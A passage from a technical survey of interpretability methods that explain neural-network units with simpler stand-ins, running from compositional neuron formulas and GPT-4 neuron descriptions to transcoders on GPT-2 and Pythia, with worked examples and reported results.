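The COMPAS problem has since appeared with language models. Researchers who cannot inspect a closed model sometimes study an open one as a surrogate. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares such pairs and finds that two models can agree in their predictions, or in their mechanisms, without agreeing in attribution, meaning which parts of the input the output depends on. It recommends testing a surrogate at the level at which researchers intend to interpret it.

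### Compared with unit-by-unit approximation

Training data is easy to get when imitating the whole network, because the network can label any input. But each label gives only the network's final output, which is not enough for some functions, such as eight-input parity. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a more general reason to use the network's internal activations. It presents an algorithm that turns networks into decision trees in polynomial time, faster than any known method that learns trees from data or queries alone. The algorithm needs these activations and assumes that they represent the intermediate steps of a suitable tree.

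A surrogate for the whole network is clearly smaller than a set of surrogates for all its units. TREPAN described each of its networks in about ten splits. Ten splits for every MLP neuron in Gemma 3 4B would come to about 3.5 million, and they would still need to be connected. The difference in size shrinks when the network computes a function that has no short description in terms of its inputs.

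A surrogate's errors are less informative when it imitates a whole network than when it imitates one unit. When TREPAN's tree disagrees with the network, the cause might be the limit on splits, unrealistic queries or a real irregularity in the network, and the disagreement doesn't show which part of the network is involved. A surrogate for one unit can fail for similar reasons, but it is at least clear which unit it failed to imitate.

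The methods differ most clearly in how they treat the network's intermediate steps. A surrogate fitted to outputs need not reproduce those steps, and Frosst and Hinton chose the soft decision tree partly because it doesn't. FitNets match the network at one intermediate point. The explainer network matches two later layers and inserts its own part filters before them. A transcoder distills a single MLP layer, so it has to reproduce that layer's output, not just the network's final answer.

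## 2020 to 2023: formulas, hand-set weights and text descriptions for single units

Imitating a whole network leaves its hidden units unexplained. From 2020, several groups returned to single units, in networks much larger than those of the 1990s. Instead of rules about the layer below, they used logical formulas about things visible in a photograph, algebraic formulas, and English phrases as stand-ins for the units. One group rebuilt ten units by setting all the weights by hand.

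### Formulas over labelled concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, built on NetDissect, an earlier method that labels a unit in an image classifier with a single concept. NetDissect needs photographs in which people have outlined and named the regions, so that every pixel comes with a list of concepts such as "water" or "blue". It counts the unit as on at the 0.5% of pixels where its activation is highest, and picks the concept with the highest intersection over union,

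$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels where the unit is on and the concept is present}}{\text{pixels where the unit is on or the concept is present}}.$$

This is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap.

Mu and Andreas allowed formulas that join several concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a unit is on at 100 pixels, water covers 300, and 60 pixels belong to both. "Water" then scores 60/340, or 0.18. If 200 of the water pixels are blue, including 10 of the shared 60, then "water and not blue" covers 100 pixels, shares 50 with the unit and scores 50/150, or 0.33. One real unit's formula is "(water or river) and not blue".

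The photographs contain 1,105 concepts, so there are more than $10^{34}$ ways to write a formula with ten of them. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which scores each concept on its own, keeps the ten best, extends each of those by one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best again, and repeats. If concepts can be joined with "and", "or" or "and not", finding a formula of ten concepts this way takes about 300,000 evaluations.

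Beam search can miss the best formula if the shorter formulas leading up to it score badly. Later research reduced the computation the search needs but did not remove this weakness. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) first computes an upper bound on each candidate's IoU. The search can then skip any candidate whose bound is below the scores already in the beam and still find the best formula the beam can reach. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) includes a similar search, which sorts candidates by their bounds and stops at the first one whose bound is too low. Even with a better search, the highest-scoring formula may have a low score.

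Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per formula to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. NetDissect had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17 and includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields.

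These scores are low in absolute terms. If a formula and a unit cover equally many pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means they share about 18% of them, compared with 11% for an IoU of 0.059. The scores are low partly because of the threshold. A unit that is on at 0.5% of pixels can't score above 0.1 with a formula that covers 5% of them, even if the formula includes every pixel where the unit is on. Mu and Andreas suspect that noise and unlabelled concepts also lower the scores.

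They inspected 128 of the units by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The rest responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88, the words in the formula have no obvious connection, but the images have something in common. For example, "cradle or bus or fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

Longer formulas also gave the units more distinct labels. With single concepts, 15 units had the label "pool table", but with ten concepts no two units had the same formula. Mu and Andreas interpret this as specialisation. Some of the difference would occur anyway, because there are so many possible formulas that even similar units would rarely get the same one.

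They also studied a pre-transformer language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were words, parts of speech and the share of words the two sentences have in common. Many units matched crude rules. For example, Unit 39 is on mostly when the second sentence contains "nobody", and it pushes the model towards "contradiction". The image classifier was more accurate when well-explained units were on (a correlation of 0.31), but the language model was less accurate (−0.60), probably because a short rule about words can only describe a shortcut.

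The formulas made it possible to predict some of the models' mistakes. The language model correctly predicted that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When Mu and Andreas changed the conclusion to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", its prediction became "contradiction". In the image classifier, a unit for non-blue water contributes to the class "swimming hole", and turning the water blue in one picture changed the prediction to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake, so the formula probably reflected a bias in their shared training images.

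These are hand-picked successes, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, objects that Mu and Andreas did not validate how well the explanations are grounded in the model. They also asked whether formulas could replace units inside a network, so that a simple classifier could run on concept detectors alone, but left the question open. The formulas probably could not replace the units in the image classifier, because the two overlap so little.

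Unlike rule extraction, the method explains a unit with concepts from human labels rather than with the layers below it, so a formula describes what the unit responds to but not how the network computes the response. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the method needs images with outlined, labelled regions and mainly suits convolutional networks. *Clustered Compositional Explanations* fits formulas to several ranges of activation, whereas Mu and Andreas considered only the highest.

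### Algebra for the parts of a graph network

A unit that computes a continuous quantity may be easier to describe with algebra than with logic. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict how simulated particles accelerate under forces such as gravity or springs, then searched for formulas inside the networks.

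They used a graph network, which consists of two smaller networks. The first, $\phi^e$, computes a "message" for each pair of particles from their properties $v_i$ and $v_j$, such as position, mass and charge. The network adds up the messages arriving at a particle, and the second part, $\phi^v$, converts the sum into an acceleration:

$$\hat{a}_i = \phi^v\Big(v_i,\ \sum_j \phi^e(v_i, v_j)\Big).$$

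In physics, the forces on a particle also add up, and dividing the total by its mass gives the acceleration. The messages could therefore be forces, but ordinary training does not make them forces. Each message had 100 components, while a force has two or three.

Cranmer and colleagues argue that the number of components in a message matters. If the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, converting two messages into accelerations and adding the results must give the same answer as adding the messages first and then converting the sum, so $\phi^v$ must be linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as the force and this linear step is reversible, the message must be a linear mix of the force's components. With 100 components the step is not reversible, so many different messages produce the same acceleration, and nothing in training favors a simple one.

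The paper compared four ways of training the network. The standard version had 100 unrestricted message components, and the "bottleneck" version had only two or three. A third had 100 components and a penalty on their absolute size, which pushes most of them to zero. The last treated each component as a random quantity and penalised its KL divergence from a fixed normal distribution. The table shows the share of variance in the main message components that is explained by a linear combination of the true forces, with the error in the predicted acceleration in brackets.

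| Simulated force | Standard | Bottleneck | Sparsity penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, two dimensions | 3% (0.047) | 100% (0.046) | 100% (0.045) | 88% (1.7) |
| Gravity, three dimensions | 0.2% (4.0) | 99% (3.6) | 98% (3.4) | 21% (9.8) |
| Electric charges, two dimensions | 2% (49) | 95% (50) | 0.4% (52) | 19% (60) |

On springs, the standard network predicted as well as the bottleneck network, even though the standard network's messages were almost unrelated to the forces. Its accuracy therefore did not indicate whether its internal workings could be interpreted. The sparsity penalty worked for springs and gravity but failed for charges, although Cranmer and colleagues describe it as giving the highest correlations. The bottleneck worked in every case, but it requires knowing the number of dimensions in advance.

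To find a formula, they recorded the message component that varied most, along with the masses, charges, positions and distance $r$ of the two particles. A program called eureqa then combined and mutated formulas at random, keeping those that were short and accurate. They chose the candidate with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per added unit of complexity. For example, if formulas of complexity 5, 9 and 11 had errors of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.045, the falls would be 0.58 and 0.05 per unit, and they would choose the second formula.

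For springs in two dimensions, the result, with its terms regrouped, was

$$0.60\,\Delta x\Big(1 - \frac{1}{r}\Big) + \Delta y\Big(1.36 - \frac{1.37}{r}\Big) - 0.0025,$$

which is close to $(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)(1 - 1/r)$. The simulated spring pulls along the line between the particles with a strength proportional to $r - 1$, so the two components of its force are proportional to $\Delta x\,(1 - 1/r)$ and $\Delta y\,(1 - 1/r)$. The message is a fixed mix of them, as the argument predicts. The search did not always succeed, especially for networks trained without the bottleneck or the sparsity penalty.

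Splitting the network into parts also makes the search feasible. If two nested functions each require trying $10^9$ formulas, searching for both together means trying $10^{18}$ combinations. A trained network supplies the intermediate values, so each function can be searched for separately.

The last application had no known answer. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict how much excess matter surrounds each of 215,854 clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe. Only one message component carried information, and the search produced

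$$\text{excess} = a + \frac{S}{b + c\,M}, \qquad S = \sum_{j} \frac{k + M_j}{p + (q\,d_j)^{s}},$$

where $M$ is the clump's own mass, $M_j$ and $d_j$ are the mass and distance of each neighbouring clump, and $a$, $b$, $c$, $k$, $p$, $q$ and $s$ are constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the clumps and tested the results on those. The network's average error rose from 0.063 on its training data to 0.142 on the dense clumps, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. This is a success for a physicist, but the formula fails to explain the network on the dense clumps, where their outputs must differ by at least 0.053 on average, the gap between their average errors. After replacing the network's parts with formulas, they also refitted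 the constants to the original data, which corrects accumulated errors but works against fidelity to the network by removing the network's own errors. In Zhou's terms, this is rule extraction using networks.

### Curve detectors with hand-set weights

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the steps by which the layers below produce a unit's activation, which neither of the previous two methods does. They did this for ten units of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each unit responds to curves in its own range of orientations. A companion article, *Curve Detectors*, gives the reasons for choosing these units: researchers widely agree that the first layer of such networks often detects edges, curve detectors seem only a modest step beyond that, and artificial curves for testing are easy to generate.

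The weights into a curve unit are hard to interpret without knowing what the units they come from respond to. The researchers therefore worked out what the units in each layer respond to, then used the weights between them to explain how each layer builds on the one before. The first layer detects edges. The next layers combine edges into rough lines, then into lines and simple curves, and finally into full curve detectors. The pattern is similar at each step, with a unit having positive weights from lower-level shapes that lie along the tangent of its own shape.

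The ten curve units are nearly identical except for rotation, and the same is true of many families of units in earlier layers. Because of this symmetry, one description covers a whole family, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

To test the recipe, one of the researchers wrote a small program that filled in the weights of an empty network without looking at the original weights. The resulting network has about 50,000 parameters and builds up to curve detectors over five layers. On synthetic curves, the artificial units approximated the original ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to colour and texture.

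A stand-in fitted to recorded activations can match a unit through an accident of the data, as $10x_1$ matched $h$ in the first section. This test rules out that problem because the weights were set by hand from an understanding of the circuit, so the agreement is good evidence that the recipe is right about curves. It is weaker evidence about photographs, which are full of the colours and textures that the artificial units handled badly. A match on synthetic curves also doesn't show how well the rest of the classifier would work with the artificial units in place of the natural ones.

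Of the methods from these years, this one comes closest to explaining a unit through lower-level features, layer by layer, down to the pixels. It also avoids DeepRED's explosion of rules, because it doesn't merge the layers into one list. But it requires expert labour, and the work on ten units filled several long articles.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) automates part of the work by pruning a network to a sparse subnetwork that preserves one unit's activations. The subnetwork keeps the original weights, so a person still has to interpret them. For a unit that detects circles, the subnetworks for arcs at different rotations used distinct weights, while those for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared weights. This is consistent with the unit assembling a circle from separate curves.

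Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched the early layers for learned features instead of single units and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps left by the ten known units.

### Descriptions in English

Language models have too many neurons for experts to study one by one. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*.

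1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and select the 20 in which the neuron is most active.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4 with the neuron's activation on every token, and ask for a short description. One result, quoted by The Decoder, is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
3. Give the description, without the activations, to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a text.
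4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

The description and the simulator together form the stand-in model. Its score is the correlation $\rho$ between its predictions and the unit's activations. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. It doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every prediction doesn't change it. After the best rescaling, the fraction of variance left unexplained is $1 - \rho^2$, which is 36% for a score of 0.8 and 98% for a score of 0.15.

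Bills and colleagues also defined a swap-in test, in which the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones in the running model:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{average change in output with the neuron fixed at its mean}}.$$

The change in output is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. A perfect description scores 1, and one that is no better than the neuron's mean scores 0. This test is expensive, so they mostly relied on the correlation, after finding that it was a reasonable proxy. (Researchers have since put text descriptions of transcoder features into a running model.)

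Most descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 reached 0.8. OpenAI concedes that most of the neurons with these high-scoring descriptions are not very interesting. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, even though half the test texts activated the neuron strongly. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Stronger explainers produced better scores, so a current model would probably do better than GPT-4 did in 2023. But no explainer can write a short and accurate description of a neuron that responds to many unrelated things.

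For this reason, Bills and colleagues also looked for weighted sums of neurons that are easier to describe. They started from a random sum, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the weights to increase its correlation with the simulated activations, and repeated the last two steps. The average score in layer 10 rose to 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons. However, the procedure selects sums because they are easy to describe, so a high score is not evidence that GPT-2 uses that sum.

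OpenAI also notes that such a description relates a neuron's activation to the input text but omits the mechanism that produces the activation and its effect on later layers. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops could help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. Because the description only captures a correlation, it could also fail badly on unfamiliar text.

### Stricter tests of the best descriptions

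The correlation score used in simulation scoring also favours covering all the cases in which a feature is active over describing them precisely. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "active on the word stop" covers every case in which the feature is active, but it is too broad.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a description can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. For example, a neuron that is active only on "2000" might be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". If the description is scored on five texts with the neuron's strongest activations and five random texts, the error shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of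 detecting the error is about 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues therefore built their test sentences from the descriptions. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and to write a sentence around each. A second set of sentences contained strings that activated the neuron, and they used GPT-3.5 to classify whether the description covered those strings. They checked the sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid.

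The neurons were active on only 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. A neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, higher scores from GPT-4 were not associated with better results (the correlation was −0.1).

This test is stricter than OpenAI's claim in one respect. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as active, while OpenAI said only that these descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. That difference could explain part of the low coverage, but not the 36% of strings that fit the description and did not activate the neuron at all. A higher threshold would only increase that share.

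They also trained a linear readout on groups of neurons to detect the described concept. The readout's F1 score, which averages precision and coverage, was 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar descriptions and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from a layer. Information about these concepts is evidently spread over many neurons, as Thrun argued about distributed representations in 1994, so a good description of one neuron doesn't mean the concept is located there.

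Huang and colleagues last tested whether the neurons have the causal effects their descriptions imply. If a neuron represents years, for example, its activation should affect how GPT-2 completes "The year after 2000 is". They replaced the activation with the one the neuron has for a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carry the concepts in their descriptions to the output. However, if several neurons represent the year, changing one may leave the answer the same even when its description is correct. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using descriptions to choose a single neuron to edit than against the descriptions themselves.

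Other researchers have used generated inputs to score descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, which scores a description by how much higher the average activation is on texts written to fit it than on unrelated texts. On artificial text modules with known descriptions, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions, and about 67% when the experimenters added noise or restricted the texts it could draw on. They also describe MAIA, in which a language model studies units of image networks by generating and editing pictures, observing the activations and planning further experiments. For artificial neurons with a known function, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier single-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

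### Neuron to Graph

Part of the difficulty is that English is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues note that people disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and suggest that a programming language might work better. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a kind of description that a computer can run without a language model, and tested it on a six-layer transformer with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

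The method prunes texts in which the neuron is highly active. In each text, it finds the token with the highest activation and removes all the others. It then restores the preceding tokens one by one, starting with the nearest, until the activation is at least half its original value.

**Importance.** It replaces each remaining token with a blank and computes

$$1 - \frac{\text{activation with the blank}}{\text{original activation}}.$$

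A token is important if this value is above a threshold. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, but its explanation requires this version.)

The method uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to generate substitutes for the important tokens, and keeps every variant that still produces at least half the activation.

The method assembles the surviving sequences into a tree that runs backwards from the active token. Unimportant positions become wildcards, and the end of each path records how active the neuron was.

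To predict the activation on a new token, the program looks for the token at the top of the tree and follows the preceding text down the branches. If it reaches the end of a path, it returns the activation stored there; otherwise it returns zero. One neuron's graph predicts activation on "except" when certain words come before it. Because the graphs are structured data, researchers can search them for neurons that respond to a given word, or compare neurons automatically.

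Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one graphics card, or nine seconds per neuron. Foote and colleagues gave the method ten of each neuron's 20 most activating texts and tested the graph on the other ten. A neuron counted as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. The graphs predicted firing better than two simple baselines, including a table of single tokens without context.

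The test conditions were favourable because the transformer's activation function is designed to make each neuron respond to one thing, and all the test texts came from the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly. A graph can therefore pass this test and still miss what the neuron does at lower activations. A list of token sequences also suits neurons that respond to particular phrases better than those that respond to a topic, because writers can express a topic in many ways. The decision trees that Singh and colleagues fitted to OthelloGPT in 2025 are also formal descriptions, and they did pass a swap-in test, but they relied on a game whose relevant concepts researchers could list in advance.

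## 2024 to 2026: replacing one layer with a wider, sparser one

Many neurons in language models each respond to unrelated things, so from 2024 some researchers fitted stand-ins to whole MLP layers instead of single units. A stand-in only has to match the layer's output, so it can divide the work among its own hidden units, and training can push each unit to respond to one thing.

### Superposition

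The reason to expect better units than the neurons is superposition, the packing of many features into fewer neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a surname. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect with networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them using a ReLU. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions in the plane. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

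Colours show why it helps for some features to be absent. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red with one third of the full amount of red has coordinates (1/3, 0), but so does a salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If no colour may contain more than two of the three primaries, salmon can't occur, and every point corresponds to exactly one mixture.

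Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks in which each feature has its own neuron, but they say it is very unclear how much their small networks reveal about real ones. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, came closer to a realistic test. They trained a language model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, only eight of which could be active at once, and then distilled one of these layers into an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons. Each sparse neuron mapped mostly to about 20 ordinary ones, while each ordinary neuron drew mostly on about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron mixed features for body parts, time expressions and the verbs that follow "they". Because the experimenters imposed this compression, the result shows that superposition can produce such neurons, but not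 that it is the usual cause.

### What a transcoder computes

The sparse autoencoder, the older tool for undoing superposition, turns a vector of activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active, and rebuilds the vector from that list. A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it has to reproduce the layer's computation rather than redescribe the result. Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier proposals, called "MLP stretchers" and "predicting future activations", that nobody had explored in detail.

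For a layer input $x$, the transcoder computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one hidden unit, which researchers also call a feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $d_i$, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

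$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i(x)|,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second a penalty for activity. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features for every number in the layer's input. For GPT-2 small, whose layers take in 768 numbers, that makes 24,576 features, eight times as many as the layer has neurons.

Published versions use different nonlinearities. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists ReLU for the GPT-2 transcoders, JumpReLU (which sets everything below a threshold to zero) for Google's Gemma Scope, and TopK for Llama Scope. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

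A layer with two neurons is enough to see the loss at work. Suppose $x_1$ measures how strongly a surname is present and $x_2$ does the same for a year. The neurons are

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and the layer outputs the pair $(n_2,\; n_1 + n_2)$. A surname alone, (2, 0), sets both neurons to 2 and gives the output (2, 4). A year alone, (0, 1), gives (0, 1). The first neuron responds to both concepts, so neither "surname" nor "year" describes it.

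A transcoder with two features, $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 2)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$ reproduces both outputs exactly, with one active feature each time. When the surname and the year occur together, as (2, 1), the layer outputs (1, 4), but the transcoder outputs 2(1, 2) + 1(0, 1) = (2, 5). The squared error is 2 and the penalty is 3λ.

If the concepts only have these strengths, a third feature can remove the error. The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1/2 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, and its decoder vector (−1, −1) corrects the output to (1, 4). The loss on that input changes from 2 + 3λ to 4λ, which is lower when λ is below 2. Transcoders are wide partly to make room for features that represent such combinations of concepts.

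The transcoder could also copy the two neurons and make no error on any input. A surname alone would then activate two features and incur a penalty of 4λ instead of 2λ, so only the penalty favours the readable version. With the penalty as written, halving a feature's encoder weights and bias and doubling its decoder vector halves the penalty without changing the output. Some versions prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder vectors, or by multiplying each activation by that length in the penalty. With the multiplication, the penalty for a surname alone is 4.8λ for the copied neurons and 4.5λ for the single feature, a much narrower margin.

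### Tracing a feature to the features below it

A transformer keeps a running total for each token, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. The input to a later layer is therefore a sum of everything that earlier layers have written (apart from a rescaling step). A feature $j$ in the later layer takes the product of its encoder vector with that sum, so its activation splits into separate contributions. If transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, an earlier feature $i$ on the same token contributes

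$$z_i(x)\,\times\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

Only the first factor depends on the input. The second can be computed from the weights without running the model. In the example, suppose a later feature has the encoder vector (1, 1). Its connection to the surname feature is (1, 2) · (1, 1) = 3, and its connection to the year feature is 1. On the input (2, 0), the surname feature contributes 2 × 3 = 6.

Sparse autoencoders can't provide such a constant. With autoencoders before and after the layer, the original neurons still lie between the two sets of features, and the strength of a connection depends on which neurons are on. A small increase in $x_1$ changes the layer's output by (1, 2) per unit when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, but by (0, 1) when it is smaller. The surname's effect on the later feature is therefore 3 in one case and 1 in the other. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature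 for Polish surnames. If it matters on one input, we still can't tell whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish ones always do.

The transcoder's constant describes the transcoder on every input, but it describes the original layer only where the transcoder is faithful to it. When $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$, for example, the true effect is 1, but the transcoder still gives 3.

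The same multiplication also shows which tokens activate a feature most directly. At the bottom of the network, it multiplies the feature's encoder vector by each token's embedding, the vector with which the model first represents that token. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames.

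To explain a feature on a particular input, the algorithm computes the contributions of all earlier features and attention heads, keeps the largest few, and repeats the step for each of those. Like DeepRED, it works down through the layers, but it limits the number of paths by discarding the weaker contributions at every step, which leaves them out of the explanation. It also simplifies the computation by treating the rescaling before each layer as multiplication by a constant and by taking as given how much each attention head attends to each token. Because it takes attention as given, it can show what information a head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attends to that token.

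### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters) and two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion). At equal sparsity, swapping in a transcoder raised the model's loss no more than swapping in an autoencoder, and the transcoders' advantage appeared to grow with model size. But they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so the autoencoders may have performed worse than they could have.

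They also inspected 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which method had produced them. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, a difference that could easily be chance. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 autoencoder features responded to a single token regardless of context, leaving 35 and 22 with a pattern that depends on context. This difference is more interesting, but it comes from a single pair of models.

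In a harder test, the experimenters tried to work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. They could use connections computed from the weights, and they could run the tracing algorithm on inputs whose words stayed hidden. For feature 355 in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, they began with one strongly activating token. The largest contributions on that token came from features for semicolons, and contributions from earlier tokens came from features for an opening bracket, for surnames, and for years such as 1973 and 1966. The experimenters guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between citations in brackets. The texts that activate it most strongly contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" and similar citations. Because the experimenters guessed before looking at these texts, they could not interpret the circuit to fit a known answer. They ran nine such studies,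 too few to estimate a success rate.

The best-known case in the paper is the greater-than circuit. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had already shown that MLP layer 10 is important for this and analysed its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit number, and picked the transcoder features whose activations varied most. They traced these features back to two-digit numbers through one attention head in the previous layer. Each feature responds to years in a certain range and raises the probability of years after that range.

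They then kept only the $k$ most variable features or neurons, set the others in the layer to zero, and measured how well the model still ranked later years above earlier ones. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because it raised the scores of all two-digit numbers about equally. Without it, a handful of features recovered most of the original performance, though even the full transcoder performed worse than the original model. This is good evidence for a compact description, but they removed the 24th feature after seeing the result, and someone studying an unfamiliar task would have less information to guide such a choice.

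### Copies of the original neurons

In the two-neuron example, a transcoder could reach zero error by copying the neurons. An independent post, *Sparse MLP Distillation*, found that this copying happens in practice. Its experiment distilled the second MLP layer of a small model trained on children's stories into a layer four times as wide, with a penalty on activity. About 29% of the new units, roughly one for every original neuron, had decoder vectors almost identical to those of original neurons. The post calls these units "neuron simulators".

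The copies were active much more often than the other units and accounted for most of the reconstruction. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how clearly a unit responds to one thing, the copies scored 1.2 on average, the other units 2.8, and the features of a sparse autoencoder 3.2. Even with the weakest penalty, the reconstruction error was three times the autoencoder's, though the comparison is a little unfair because an autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce. A stronger penalty raised the error further and left many units permanently inactive.

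The copies were hard to recognise from their encoder weights alone. Their encoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.15 with those of the neurons they copied, yet one copy's activations had a correlation of 0.99 with its neuron's.

A commenter on the post got better results on a four-layer model. With a much stronger penalty, the copies almost disappeared, and nearly all the active units seemed interpretable. Substituting the sparse layers one at a time recovered 81% to 96% of the loss that zeroing the original layer would cause. The weak result in the post therefore seems partly due to its settings. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski found in 2026 that neuron copies make up a substantial fraction of the active features in the late layers of 13 published transcoders.

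Another objection in the post is that a feature may be spread over several consecutive MLP layers, which a replacement for a single layer can't capture. Cross-layer transcoders are an attempt to deal with this.

Korznikov and colleagues could check transcoders and sparse autoencoders against a known answer, because the features to find were their sparse layer's own neurons. The average cosine similarity between a true output vector and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. Having to predict the layer's output from its input evidently ruled out some convenient but wrong solutions for the transcoder, though 0.71 is still far from full recovery.

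### Skip transcoders

A transcoder with 32 active features can respond to small changes in its input in at most 32 independent directions, since each active feature contributes one. An ordinary MLP layer has no such limit. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, dealt with this by adding a direct linear path from input to output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

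The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ handles whatever part of the layer's behaviour is linear, and the features handle the rest.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from texts that activate it, then used only that description to judge which of 100 new texts also activate it. The feature's detection score is the share of texts judged correctly. Half of the new texts activate the feature, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the detection score and the increase in loss when the stand-in replaces the original layer.

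| Model | Active features | Detection: autoencoder / transcoder / skip | Loss increase: autoencoder / transcoder / skip |
|---|---|---|---|
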